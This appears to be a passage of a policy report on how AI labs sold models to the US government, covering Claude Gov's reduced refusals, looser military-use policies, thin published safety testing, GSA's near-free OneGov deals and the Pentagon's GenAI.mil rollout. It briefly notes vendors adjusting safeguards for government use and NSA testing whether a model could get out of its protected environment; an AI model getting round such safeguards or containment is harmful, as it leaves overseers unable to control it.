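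### A model that refuses less often

A public chatbot might treat a document with secret markings as a leak and refuse to summarize it, which would make the chatbot useless to an intelligence analyst whose documents nearly all have such markings. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, important foreign languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data.

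In its lawsuit, Anthropic said that Claude Gov was less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis. It also described a version it had fine-tuned for classified networks.

How Anthropic reduced the refusals is less clear. According to the court, the public version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes the model's behavior, separate safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity as it happens, and the usage policy. Either of the first two can cause a refusal. The court found that Claude Gov has "different safeguards" but did not say what they are, and Anthropic's announcement gives no refusal rates.

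The usage policy, by contrast, is a promise by the customer. A model can carry out a request that the contract forbids, or refuse one that the contract allows. Anthropic made Claude Gov less likely to refuse to discuss military operations, but that change did not give the Pentagon permission to use it for every kind of operation.

OpenAI, Google and xAI did not announce similar changes in model behavior when they launched their government products. ChatGPT Gov used the same GPT-4o model as the commercial product. OpenAI and xAI did not describe their custom national security versions, which may behave differently from their commercial models.

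### Looser rules on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. The company then rewrote the policy without announcing the change, and The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported it two days later. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer included a general ban on military use.

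OpenAI said it wanted clear, universal principles that people could easily remember. A spokesperson said more specifically that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and that the new policy would allow "the ability to have these discussions".

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized legality over safety. Much weapons development is legal, and she warned that inaccurate models could make military operations less precise and increase civilian casualties. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of AI and the military, objected that under OpenAI's restriction on weapons, a company could support the command systems that direct a weapon and still claim to have nothing to do with its use.

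The policy's wording probably changed more than actual practice did at the time. OpenAI had earlier declined to say whether it would enforce the old ban, and some military staff already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. But the rewrite removed an obstacle to the Pentagon agreement of June 2025, which OpenAI could hardly have signed with a published ban on "military and warfare".

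Anthropic instead kept strict rules for the public and wrote exceptions into contracts with chosen agencies. The exceptions it announced in June 2024 allowed legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, such as uncovering human trafficking or sabotage campaigns, or warning of military activity. Its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons still applied. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, the company's category for models it did not consider capable enough to need its stricter protections.

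The permitted uses seem to have grown by 2026. In its lawsuit, Anthropic listed offensive cyber operations among Claude's defense applications, although it had kept its ban on malicious cyber operations in 2024. It may have widened the exceptions, or it may never have considered an authorized military operation malicious. Its public descriptions of the contract terms don't make clear which.

After employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, five months before its Pentagon agreement.

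OpenAI needed fewer special terms than Anthropic because its general rules had become more permissive. ChatGPT Gov came with the same usage policies as OpenAI's other services. In September 2025, Gizmodo compared the two companies' rules on surveillance. OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might still allow legally authorized monitoring. Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance were broader, had fewer exceptions, and applied even to agencies that used Claude for national security.

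Anthropic's general *Usage Policy* would still rule out much military work, since it prohibits software for targeting and fire control and the use of Anthropic's products for battlefield management. The company may tailor these restrictions for government customers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and safeguards adequately reduce the risk of harm. This leaves the decision with Anthropic, but in 2026 the Pentagon refused to accept a supplier's limits on lawful military use.

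### What is known about testing

Security authorization provides little evidence about how a model behaves, such as whether it will invent a source or misread a satellite report. Assessors for FedRAMP and the Impact Levels examine how well a company protects a cloud service and the data in it. OpenAI's FedRAMP application, for instance, involved evidence about secure configurations and automated checks.

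Anthropic said that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". This could mean that Anthropic repeated every test on the modified models, or that it followed the same general procedure. The difference matters because the changes to Claude Gov affected refusals, which safety tests commonly measure, so a good result for the public model would not show how often the government version helps with dangerous requests.

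Anthropic's complaint says that in 2024 it became the first frontier lab to work with the Department of Energy on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment, but it doesn't include the results. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, the two uses it refused to allow. The Pentagon therefore could not use Anthropic's general safety testing to judge whether Claude would be reliable for either.

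Tests of the public model are more informative for the standard versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, because the companies don't describe any changes to the model itself. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov, the government's Los Alamos National Laboratory was also studying how researchers could safely use models such as GPT-4o in biology laboratories.

xAI's announcement did not mention safety testing at all, although the company had particular reason to discuss it. It launched the suite days after apologizing for Grok's antisemitic posts, as Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies* pointed out. xAI did not explain in the announcement what it had changed in Grok since those posts, or whether government customers would get extra checks.

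None of the four companies' announcements includes test results for a government version or compares its behavior with the public model's. Agencies may have received such results privately, but outsiders cannot tell whether the changes made the models more useful for legitimate classified work without also making them easier to misuse.

### Product tailoring or a tie to the state

Companies often adapt software for customers with special security needs, and much of what the labs did for government fits that pattern. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce the differences between its FedRAMP and commercial versions. Customers outside government can also seek looser safeguards. Anthropic lets vetted customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards.

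Claude Gov is harder to describe as ordinary tailoring. Anthropic built it based on feedback from national security agencies, changed how the model handled their work, and employed staff with security clearances to support it. The prototypes Anthropic planned to fine-tune on Pentagon data would have gone further. Training a model to handle military documents is development work for the state, even if the company owns the result.

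The commercial incentive also went beyond the small payments under the prototype agreements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that, before the dispute, Anthropic had expected its annual recurring revenue from the public sector to reach several hundred million dollars in 2026 and had projected a business worth billions within five years. Revenue on that scale gives a lab a reason to consider what government customers want when it plans a new model.

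The 2026 break is a rough test of how dependent the Pentagon had become on Anthropic. In June, more than three months after Hegseth ordered the department to stop using Claude within six months, it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September 10, its technology chief said 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The department missed its deadline but replaced most of a specialized product in just over six months.

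Anthropic kept developing its commercial models and pursuing public-sector customers. By October 2026 it had made a separate government product generally available, with its coding tool and a version for Microsoft 365 in early access (Anthropic, *Claude for Government is now generally available*).

On this evidence, Claude Gov tied part of Anthropic's development to the government, but only for a specialized version that either side could abandon. The tie would be much stronger if the Pentagon's requests had changed the models Anthropic sells to everyone else, and nothing in the public accounts of Claude Gov shows that they did. Ordinary tailoring better explains ChatGPT Gov, Gemini for Government and the Grok products on sale at launch. The custom models that OpenAI and xAI advertised might tie those companies to the government as closely as Claude Gov tied Anthropic, depending on how much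 of the training they do to the government's requirements.

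## Near-free AI for civilian agencies

Most civilian agencies did not need a model adapted to secret documents. The labs' ordinary products could already draft letters, summarize reports and analyze data. GSA negotiated prices through its OneGov program that, from August 2025, let an agency get one of these products for its entire staff for a dollar or less.

OneGov rests on the idea that the government gets a better price when it bargains as one buyer. Agencies often pay different rates for identical software, according to GSA's *OneGov IT* page. OneGov gives them all the same starting price. Each agency still places its own order under the normal rules, usually through a reseller.

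### The four offers

OpenAI made the first $1 offer. GSA announced that agencies would get a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, plus unlimited use of the advanced models for 60 days. Anthropic was already preparing a matching offer, according to *Federal agencies can buy ChatGPT for $1 through GSA deal* (2025) in the trade publication FedScoop.

GSA announced Anthropic's deal six days later and opened it to Congress and the courts as well as civilian executive agencies. Later that month, GSA (2025) announced Google's 47-cent offer. xAI's deal came last, in September, at 42 cents for 18 months, which GSA described as the lowest price and longest term so far.

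| Lab | Announced | Price per agency | Product | Term | Expiry, with extensions | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 6, 2025 | $1 | ChatGPT Enterprise | One year | August 13, 2026, then September 30 | Unlimited use of advanced models beyond 60 days |
| Anthropic | August 12, 2025 | $1 | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | Up to one year | August 10, 2026, then September 30 and October 31 | Models other than Haiku and Sonnet; use by the Pentagon |
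| Google | August 21, 2025 | $0.47 | Gemini for Government | One year | September 30, 2026, then November 15 and February 28, 2027 | General cloud services, which were 20% off |
| xAI | September 25, 2025 | $0.42 | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | 18 months | March 14, 2027 | Higher usage limits; versions aligned with FedRAMP and the Impact Levels |

An agency that read only the announcements could have missed some of the limits. GSA said agencies would get Anthropic's frontier models, with updates as new capabilities came out. *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a sales sheet from Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the orders, repeats that promise but restricts the $1 price to the "Haiku and Sonnet base models", which excludes Opus, Anthropic's larger and more expensive line.

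The documents also conflict on basic terms. GSA announced that Google's offer was valid through 2026, and FedScoop explained that 47 cents would buy one year of use. But Carahsoft's *Gemini for Government via GSA OneGov* gave September 30, 2026 as the last day. GSA's list priced ChatGPT at $1 per user, although GSA and OpenAI had both announced $1 per agency, a difference of $999 for an agency with 1,000 users.

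Other technology companies made similar offers. Perplexity charged agencies 25 cents each for its AI search tool. Microsoft included a free year of its Copilot assistant, and Amazon promised up to $1 billion in credits for its cloud services. GSA also ran USAi, a shared platform where agencies could evaluate AI models. It was free until about the start of September 2026, when GSA began charging a platform fee plus the cost of usage, as Will reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026).

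### From $191,000 to $1

Before the OpenAI deal, GSA's schedule listed ChatGPT Enterprise at $191 per user per year. In an example a GSA spokesperson gave for the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 for a year at that price but would pay $1 under OneGov. An agency with 5,000 users would also pay $1, instead of $955,000.

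In September 2026, GSA (2026) reported that OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion since the program began, through price cuts like this one. About $1.4 billion of that came from AI agreements, which GSA said had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is more people than the federal civilian workforce, so GSA presumably included military staff or counted some people twice.

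GSA's announcement didn't explain how it calculated the $1.4 billion. The figure works out to $400 for each of 3.5 million employees, more than twice the old price of $191 for a year of ChatGPT. GSA probably counted more expensive products, several products for the same person, or more than a year of use.

The claim also depends on how many subscriptions agencies would otherwise have bought. Suppose the agency with 1,000 employees had planned to buy ChatGPT for the 100 who needed it most. That would have cost $19,100, so the dollar deal saved it $19,099. The other 900 subscriptions would have cost $171,900 at list price, but the agency was never going to buy them. It benefited from them only if those employees used ChatGPT for worthwhile work.

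Most agencies were probably in that position. OpenAI had counted only about 90,000 government users by January 2025, including state and city users. AI accounts for 83% of the savings that GSA claims for OneGov, even though the program also covers Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software that the government buys in bulk. Most of the claimed savings are therefore on products that agencies had only begun to buy.

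The $1.4 billion is better understood as the list value of what the companies made available. Agencies probably saved only a small part of that in cash, though some of the benefit was real. According to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026), Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA. A full account of the savings would subtract the staff time agencies spent on training and security reviews, and any higher prices they pay later because they rely on the tools.

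### Why the labs sold below cost

The labs earned almost nothing from these sales, though the low prices made good headlines. By May 2026, Smeltzer said, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers. At a dollar each, those orders would have brought in about $120 for all the companies combined. An agency that chose Grok over ChatGPT saved 58 cents, so the labs can hardly have expected to win customers by undercutting one another.

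The companies still had to pay for computing and staff. xAI assigned engineers to help agencies set up Grok, and Anthropic offered technical support. OpenAI brought in the consulting firms Slalom and Boston Consulting Group to help with deployment and training, according to its *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). But the companies gave up much less than the list prices suggest, because an employee who asks a few questions a week uses very little computing.

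OpenAI presented its offer as a public service. It argued that public servants should help shape how AI is used and that the best way to do that was to give them good tools. It also cited a pilot in Pennsylvania in which state employees saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. If federal employees saved nearly that much time, many would want to keep the tool after the year ended, and their agencies would have to pay for it.

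The companies could also learn what government customers need, without training their models on agency files. xAI cofounder Ross Nordeen said the company would work "hand in glove" with the government to understand its needs, and engineers who help an agency install software see many of those needs directly. Usage figures also help with pricing. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he expected the vendors to use data from the promotional period to justify their renewal prices.

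Well-known government users are also good advertising. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI announced the successor to the dollar deal, described work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a national laboratory, and extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments. It estimated that about 23 million people were now eligible.

### Lock-in, competition and security

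In a March 2026 paper, Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, criticized the promotional prices. She argued that a nominal price makes a deal sound "exciting and low risk", but that agencies later have to pay to run the system, come to depend on it, and have less power to negotiate, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

She was describing lock-in, where the difficulty of switching keeps a customer with a supplier it might otherwise leave. Tillipman sees the lock-in from the AI offers as behavioral, because employees build up projects, saved instructions and habits around one product and do not want to start again. She said she "would weep" if she had to delete her Claude account. She thinks the offers may not cause much of the more familiar technical lock-in, as when an agency's records are in a format that only one program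 can read.

Her point about negotiating power depends on timing, because an agency can refuse a bad price without disrupting its work only before it adopts a chatbot. A year later, refusing means disrupting the work of thousands of people, and the supplier knows it. Tillipman noted that the Federal Acquisition Regulation warns about suppliers that price below cost to win a contract. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote, and she urged them to settle the terms of renewal while the price was still low.

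If an agency lets a subscription lapse, some of its staff may move their work to personal accounts, where the agency has no control over the data. A Thomson Reuters study found that 27% of government professionals already used AI tools their organization had not approved.

The offers may also have made it harder for other suppliers to compete. GSA acknowledges that reduced competition and harm to small businesses are among the most common concerns about OneGov. It replies that agencies remain free to choose and must still seek quotes. But a small company that needs to charge $50 per user cannot compete on price with a product that costs $1 for the whole agency. Perplexity matched the low prices, so a company outside the four labs could do it if it could afford to give away a year of service.

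A low price may also encourage agencies to adopt a product before anyone has finished checking its security. ChatGPT Enterprise was on sale for a dollar about eight months before it received FedRAMP authorization. Anthropic offered two products, and the government version supported FedRAMP High from the start. But Claude Enterprise was still awaiting authorization in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026). GSA's purchasing guide *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence", the government's newer term) accepts cloud providers that are still "in the process of obtaining authorization". The buying agency's security staff then have to decide what data employees may enter.

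Responding to critics, Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing service, said agencies had asked to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". She also argued that the government loses leverage when agencies buy separately, since each ends up with its own price and terms.

Trying a product first makes sense when its value depends so much on the task. But a trial is most useful when the buyer compares several products on the same work and decides in advance how it would stop using them. USAi suited such comparisons. An agency that gave one chatbot to all its staff for a year would learn whether they found a chatbot useful, but little about whether a competitor's would have been better. Stanton's point about leverage applies most strongly to the first purchase, while Tillipman is concerned about the second.

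### How much agencies used the tools

The figures officials quote mostly measure access. Smeltzer said in May 2026 that the AI offers had made the technology available to about 3.4 million people. FedScoop quoted OpenAI as saying it had more than one million users across federal, state and local government, but in its September announcement the company said more than one million government employees "have access", which may include people who have never used it.

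The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the clearest example of wide adoption. It gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, after Anthropic's $1 offer, as Alder reported in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). HHS's Food and Drug Administration also used Claude in Elsa, its internal chatbot. In 2026 the agency began moving Elsa to Gemini because of the administration's government-wide ban on Anthropic.

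OpenAI says that at the CDC, which is also part of HHS, ChatGPT produced most initial reports for public-health literature reviews in under 30 minutes, where such reviews had taken days or months, and that 92% of participating experts reported productivity gains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used ChatGPT to develop a preliminary model for fusion research. NASA's procurement office said OneGov had helped it "prove value". The office has been using AI to reduce the number of systems it uses to write contracts.

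Anthropic reported rapid growth despite the ban. It said that by late October 2026, about 500 federal, state and local organizations used Claude, and that use by federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. The number of people using Claude for Government each week had risen about eightfold since February. Anthropic didn't publish the starting numbers, so these increases don't show how many people use Claude.

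Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies or from officials who promoted the deals, and they had reason to choose the best cases. It shows that some agencies use the tools for real work, but not how many of the 3.5 million people with access use them regularly.

### What replaced the dollar deals

On September 10, 2026, GSA and OpenAI announced a successor to the first offer. For 27 months from October 1, agencies pay half the standard price for what they use. OpenAI also waives its license fee, normally $15 per user per month, and requires no minimum order.

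Anthropic's dollar deal got a one-month extension to October 31, according to Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. Four days before it ended, GSA and Anthropic agreed on a 40% discount on metered use, again with no minimum. Google has kept its promotional price. Its offer expired on November 15, and two days later GSA's website showed a new end date of February 28, 2027, as Will reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026). GSA's purchasing guide listed these prices in late November:

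| Product | Price | Available until |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off metered use | December 2028 |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off metered use | January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| USAi | Platform fee plus usage | No end date listed |

With metered pricing, an agency pays for tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At the 50% discount, ChatGPT costs more than the old $191 subscription once the average user consumes over $382 a year at standard prices, or about $32 a month. The agency with 1,000 users in the earlier example would pay $60,000 a year if they averaged $10 of use a month at standard prices, and $600,000 if they started using AI agents that write code for hours at a time and the average rose to $100.

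Agencies will find such costs hard to predict. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that, according to the research firm Gartner, vendors do not make clear how they count and bill tokens. An analyst at Forrester, another research firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their use regularly, and OpenAI says it will provide spending controls and usage estimates.

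The new OpenAI agreement addresses part of the problem Tillipman described. The agreement's terms, as summarized on GSA's website, include most-favored pricing, which normally means the buyer gets the best price the seller offers comparable customers. The agreement also requires OpenAI to give GSA data on usage and savings, and provides for a review after one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post about the documents. GSA could then negotiate the next price knowing how much agencies use the product.

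It is less clear that the federal government's size won it an unusually good price for Claude. In July 2026, California negotiated a 50% discount for its state departments, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). The products and starting prices may differ, but GSA got a smaller discount for the whole federal government three months later.

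Anthropic's announcement also gives a sense of how much the labs might eventually earn from government customers. Anthropic estimated that the new discounts would save these customers $1 billion. If a 40% discount saves that much, they would pay Anthropic $1.5 billion over a little more than two years for usage worth $2.5 billion at standard prices. The estimate is promotional and, much like GSA's savings figure, may assume purchases that never happen. Even a tenth of that revenue would far exceed the $8 million the Pentagon initially committed to all four labs together.

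### Introductory price or lasting bond

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the $1 price was introductory. Smeltzer had said in August that prices would "eventually increase", and metered billing replaced the first two offers to end. Google's offer also seems to be introductory. FedScoop reported that, according to the page of Google's reseller, customers must renew at a per-user price when the promotion ends.

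The new agreements have no minimum spend, so an agency can stop using ChatGPT or Claude and owe nothing further. Any lock-in has to come from the cost and trouble of switching tools rather than from a legal obligation, and HHS offers an early test of how strong that lock-in is.

On October 19, 2026, with the dollar deal about to end, HHS announced it planned to give Anthropic an award without competition so that staff could keep using Claude. It argued only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarization, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. ChatGPT and Gemini do most of those things too. Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission that the department depended on Claude, and that the trouble of switching is "not a normal justification" for skipping competition.

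HHS said the award was limited and meant to avoid a gap in service, which is a more reasonable justification than the claim that no other product would do. The FDA's move to Gemini suggests that an agency can change suppliers when officials insist, at least for a single chatbot. Replacing a tool the entire department uses would be harder.

After the award, HHS plans to hold an open competition and sign purchasing agreements with several AI suppliers. By then, its staff will have used Claude for most of a year or more, so if most orders still go to Anthropic, it will be hard to tell whether they preferred the product or just didn't want to switch.

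## GenAI.mil

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a single chatbot website for its whole workforce of about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Civilian agencies, by contrast, ordered chatbots one office at a time. For almost nine months, GenAI.mil offered only Google's Gemini for Government. ChatGPT and Grok became available on the site on August 31, 2026, well after originally planned.

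### What the site offers

To use GenAI.mil, staff need a common access card, the department's standard ID, and a connection to the military's unclassified network, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). The War Department (2025) announced that every tool on the site meets Impact Level 5, so staff can enter controlled unclassified information, such as a restricted maintenance plan. However, Navy guidance prohibits entering personally identifiable information or protected health information, according to *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026).

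Google Cloud (2025) gave mostly clerical examples of what Gemini would do on GenAI.mil, such as summarizing policy handbooks, making compliance checklists and picking out key terms in descriptions of contract work. It also mentioned risk assessments for operational planning. The software can look up relevant documents before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Google said it never uses the department's data on the platform to train its public models.

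In a memo that day, Hegseth told staff to learn the platform and use it in their daily work immediately, writing that AI should be "in your battle rhythm every single day" (Arroyo, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, 2025). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised that all three million people would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week. He listed office work, intelligence and warfighting as the main uses (DefenseScoop, *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools*, 2025), but the unclassified site mostly serves office work.

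### The chatbots it replaced

Michael said at the launch that the department had "very little to show" for the previous five years of AI work, though several military chatbots already existed. The Air Force Research Laboratory introduced NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, in June 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Soldiers also had CamoGPT and AskSage.

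By early February 2026, the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had made GenAI.mil their preferred platform, as DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported. The Air Force was retiring NIPRGPT, while the Army kept its older tools available. The Navy made GenAI.mil mandatory and gave its commands until April 30 to move. Only the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, had not made GenAI.mil its preferred platform, and it kept developing its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton.

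Army doctrine writers, who produce the manuals that give units a common language for planning and fighting, also switched to the commercial models on GenAI.mil. They started with CamoGPT because no other tool could then handle controlled unclassified information, according to Task & Purpose. They use AI to help generate ideas, correct grammar and analyze reports from exercises.

On June 26, CDAO closed GAMECHANGER, an older search engine that held more than 50,000 defense policy documents, and began moving its contents to GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini (CDAO, 2026).

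A defense official told DefenseScoop in December that people were "furious" about the change because GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT.

### Custom agents

In March 2026, Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff build an agent by describing it in ordinary language. An employee who writes award nominations every month could set up an agent that asks for the facts and drafts the submission in the right format. Google also suggested agents that prepare notes before a meeting or break a large project into steps.

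Officials soon reported large numbers of agents, but their figures are hard to reconcile. In April, Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon research official, said staff had built 100,000 agents in two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Three weeks later Stanley, the head of CDAO, told Congress that the platform had deployed over 60,000 (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). CDAO claimed "hundreds of thousands" in late June, but a few days later Stanley spoke of more than 100,000, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

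Some of these figures may include every agent created, and others only those people used. Either way, they are weak evidence of useful work, because people can easily abandon agents that took little effort to build.

Stanley said some agents in use search the U.S. Code to help staff meet legislative requirements, while others give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Wrong advice about the law of armed conflict could contribute to an unlawful decision, even though the site is meant for unclassified work.

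### Why ChatGPT and Grok came late

OpenAI and the Pentagon announced a custom version of ChatGPT in February 2026, almost seven months before it reached GenAI.mil. In mid-June, OpenAI was still promising it for early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Grok took even longer. A deal announced on December 24, 2025 called for adding it in early 2026 (Grant, *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*).

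Security work accounts for at least part of the wait. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defense official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous". Engineers have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the protected environment, and the National Security Agency then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

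This explains why the job took months, but not why OpenAI missed its July date. Grok had to meet the same Level 5 standard, so similar testing may have delayed it. Google had a head start because its commercial cloud already had Level 5 authorization.

ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom chatbots. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes Grok as offering faster and slower reasoning modes and "reusable playbooks". The Pentagon names Grok's supplier as Starshield AI, not xAI. Anthropic's Claude, which the site had listed as coming soon, was never added because the company and the Pentagon disagreed over permitted uses.

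OpenAI suggested that logistics staff might use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply and maintenance updates, and that Northern Command might use it to plan disaster relief. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat.

### How many people use it

Officials have published a new user count every month or two, but they have not always counted the same thing. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Some press coverage, including *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), reported this as a count of daily users.

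The figure was almost certainly the number of people who had ever used the site. Two weeks later CDAO put that number at over 1.6 million, and by early July it was almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, James Mazol, Michael's deputy, estimated that about half a million people used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That is about one in six of the workforce.

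A third measure appeared the same week. The Pentagon's top AI officer said more than two million people had used the site in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

| When reported | Figure | What it seems to measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February 2026 | 1.1 million | Everyone who had used the site | DefenseScoop |
| April 23 | Over 1.2 million | Everyone who had used the site | DefenseScoop |
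| June 12 | 1.5 million | Described as daily users, probably everyone so far | DefenseScoop |
| June 26 | Over 1.6 million | Everyone who had used the site | CDAO |
| July 2 | Almost 1.7 million | Probably everyone who had used the site | Kelley |
| August 31 | Over 1.7 million | Everyone who had used the site | Military Times |
| September 23 | 1.7 million | Everyone who had used the site | Harper |
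| September 23 | About 500,000 | People who use AI nearly every day | Harper |
| September 24 | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

The September figures conflict because the weekly user count is higher than the all-time total. Mazol may have quoted an old total, since the official number had been 1.7 million since July and ChatGPT and Grok probably drew in new users when they arrived. The weekly figure might also count people once for each model they tried.

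The starting figure of 80,000 users is doubtful too. Michael said the department had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025, and Mazol used the same number for the start of Trump's second term, eleven months earlier. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, NIPRGPT alone reached 80,000 users in its first three months, in 2024, and 700,000 before the Air Force shut it down. The number of users in June was about 19 times the 80,000 figure but roughly double NIPRGPT's 700,000.

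People also had strong reasons to log in whether or not they found the tools useful. Hegseth had told them to, and the Navy had made the platform mandatory. Glassman told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. Early use seems to have been light. CDAO says on its website that the first million users sent nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 each.

### Time saved and mistakes made

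The best evidence of time saved comes from officials' anecdotes. For example, Michael said an employee could load the source papers for an annual report to Congress into the site, have it draft the report, and finish in five hours instead of the usual 200 hours of staff time.

Glassman described a team that had lost staff and was struggling to produce a report for Congress. He told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later, they told him the result was the best report they had written in five years. He didn't name the report, and the team was judging its own work.

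The most detailed example involves the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In May 2026, the Pentagon told Congress that nine writers there had used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, according to Military Times. A much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months. If that comparison is fair, the corps worked at least four times as fast. The published account doesn't cover how many errors the writers had to correct or how the order compared with earlier ones.

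Experience from the field is more mixed. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on an Army brigade that used AI, though not necessarily GenAI.mil, during a realistic simulated battle at Fort Polk, Louisiana. With AI, the brigade could send its units a warning order, the first notice of a coming mission, within half an hour of receiving orders from above. But a soldier from the unit did not find AI helpful for developing courses of action, the alternative plans a staff prepares for its commander. This suggests the models were better at preparing orders than at developing the plans behind them.

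Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the task to measuring what offices gained when they gave up typewriters. That is a fair point about the whole department, but the Pentagon could still measure individual tasks. It could have two teams write the same report, one with AI and one without, and have reviewers count the errors without knowing which team used AI. It would also have to include the time employees spend checking the AI's work. Michael's five hours are a real saving only if they include comparing the draft with the source papers.

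In ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon's new Gemini-powered AI tool rolls out of the gate* (2025), computer scientist James Purtilo called for a detailed study of the rollout. An Army War College article, *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, compares generative AI to early tanks and aircraft and warns that early claims of war-winning effects are likely to mislead.

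### What users and experts worried about

The launch confused some military personnel. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on their screens, and a senior Army official said colleagues wondered whether someone had hacked their computers, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. An enlisted Air Force leader complained that the tool came without training and decided not to use it until he had clear instructions for specific tasks.

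Other users liked GenAI.mil. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures for his company and said it covered points he had not considered. A senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the military had given him, if not the best. A reservist used the platform to draft 60-day training plans and found them usable, though they lacked the correct military terms and contained some generic "AI slop".

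The most specific technical complaint came from a defense official, who told DefenseScoop that having Gemini draw on stored web pages by default was "catastrophic for accuracy". The Pentagon had announced that Gemini checked its answers against Google Search, which it said "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. Earlier military chatbots had relied on documents that users chose. Staff could turn the web material off, but the official thought beginners would not know to look for the setting.

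The disagreement is partly about different tasks. Web pages can help with a general question about a company or a new technology, but they are a poor source for a maintenance procedure if the answer might draw on an outdated or unofficial version.

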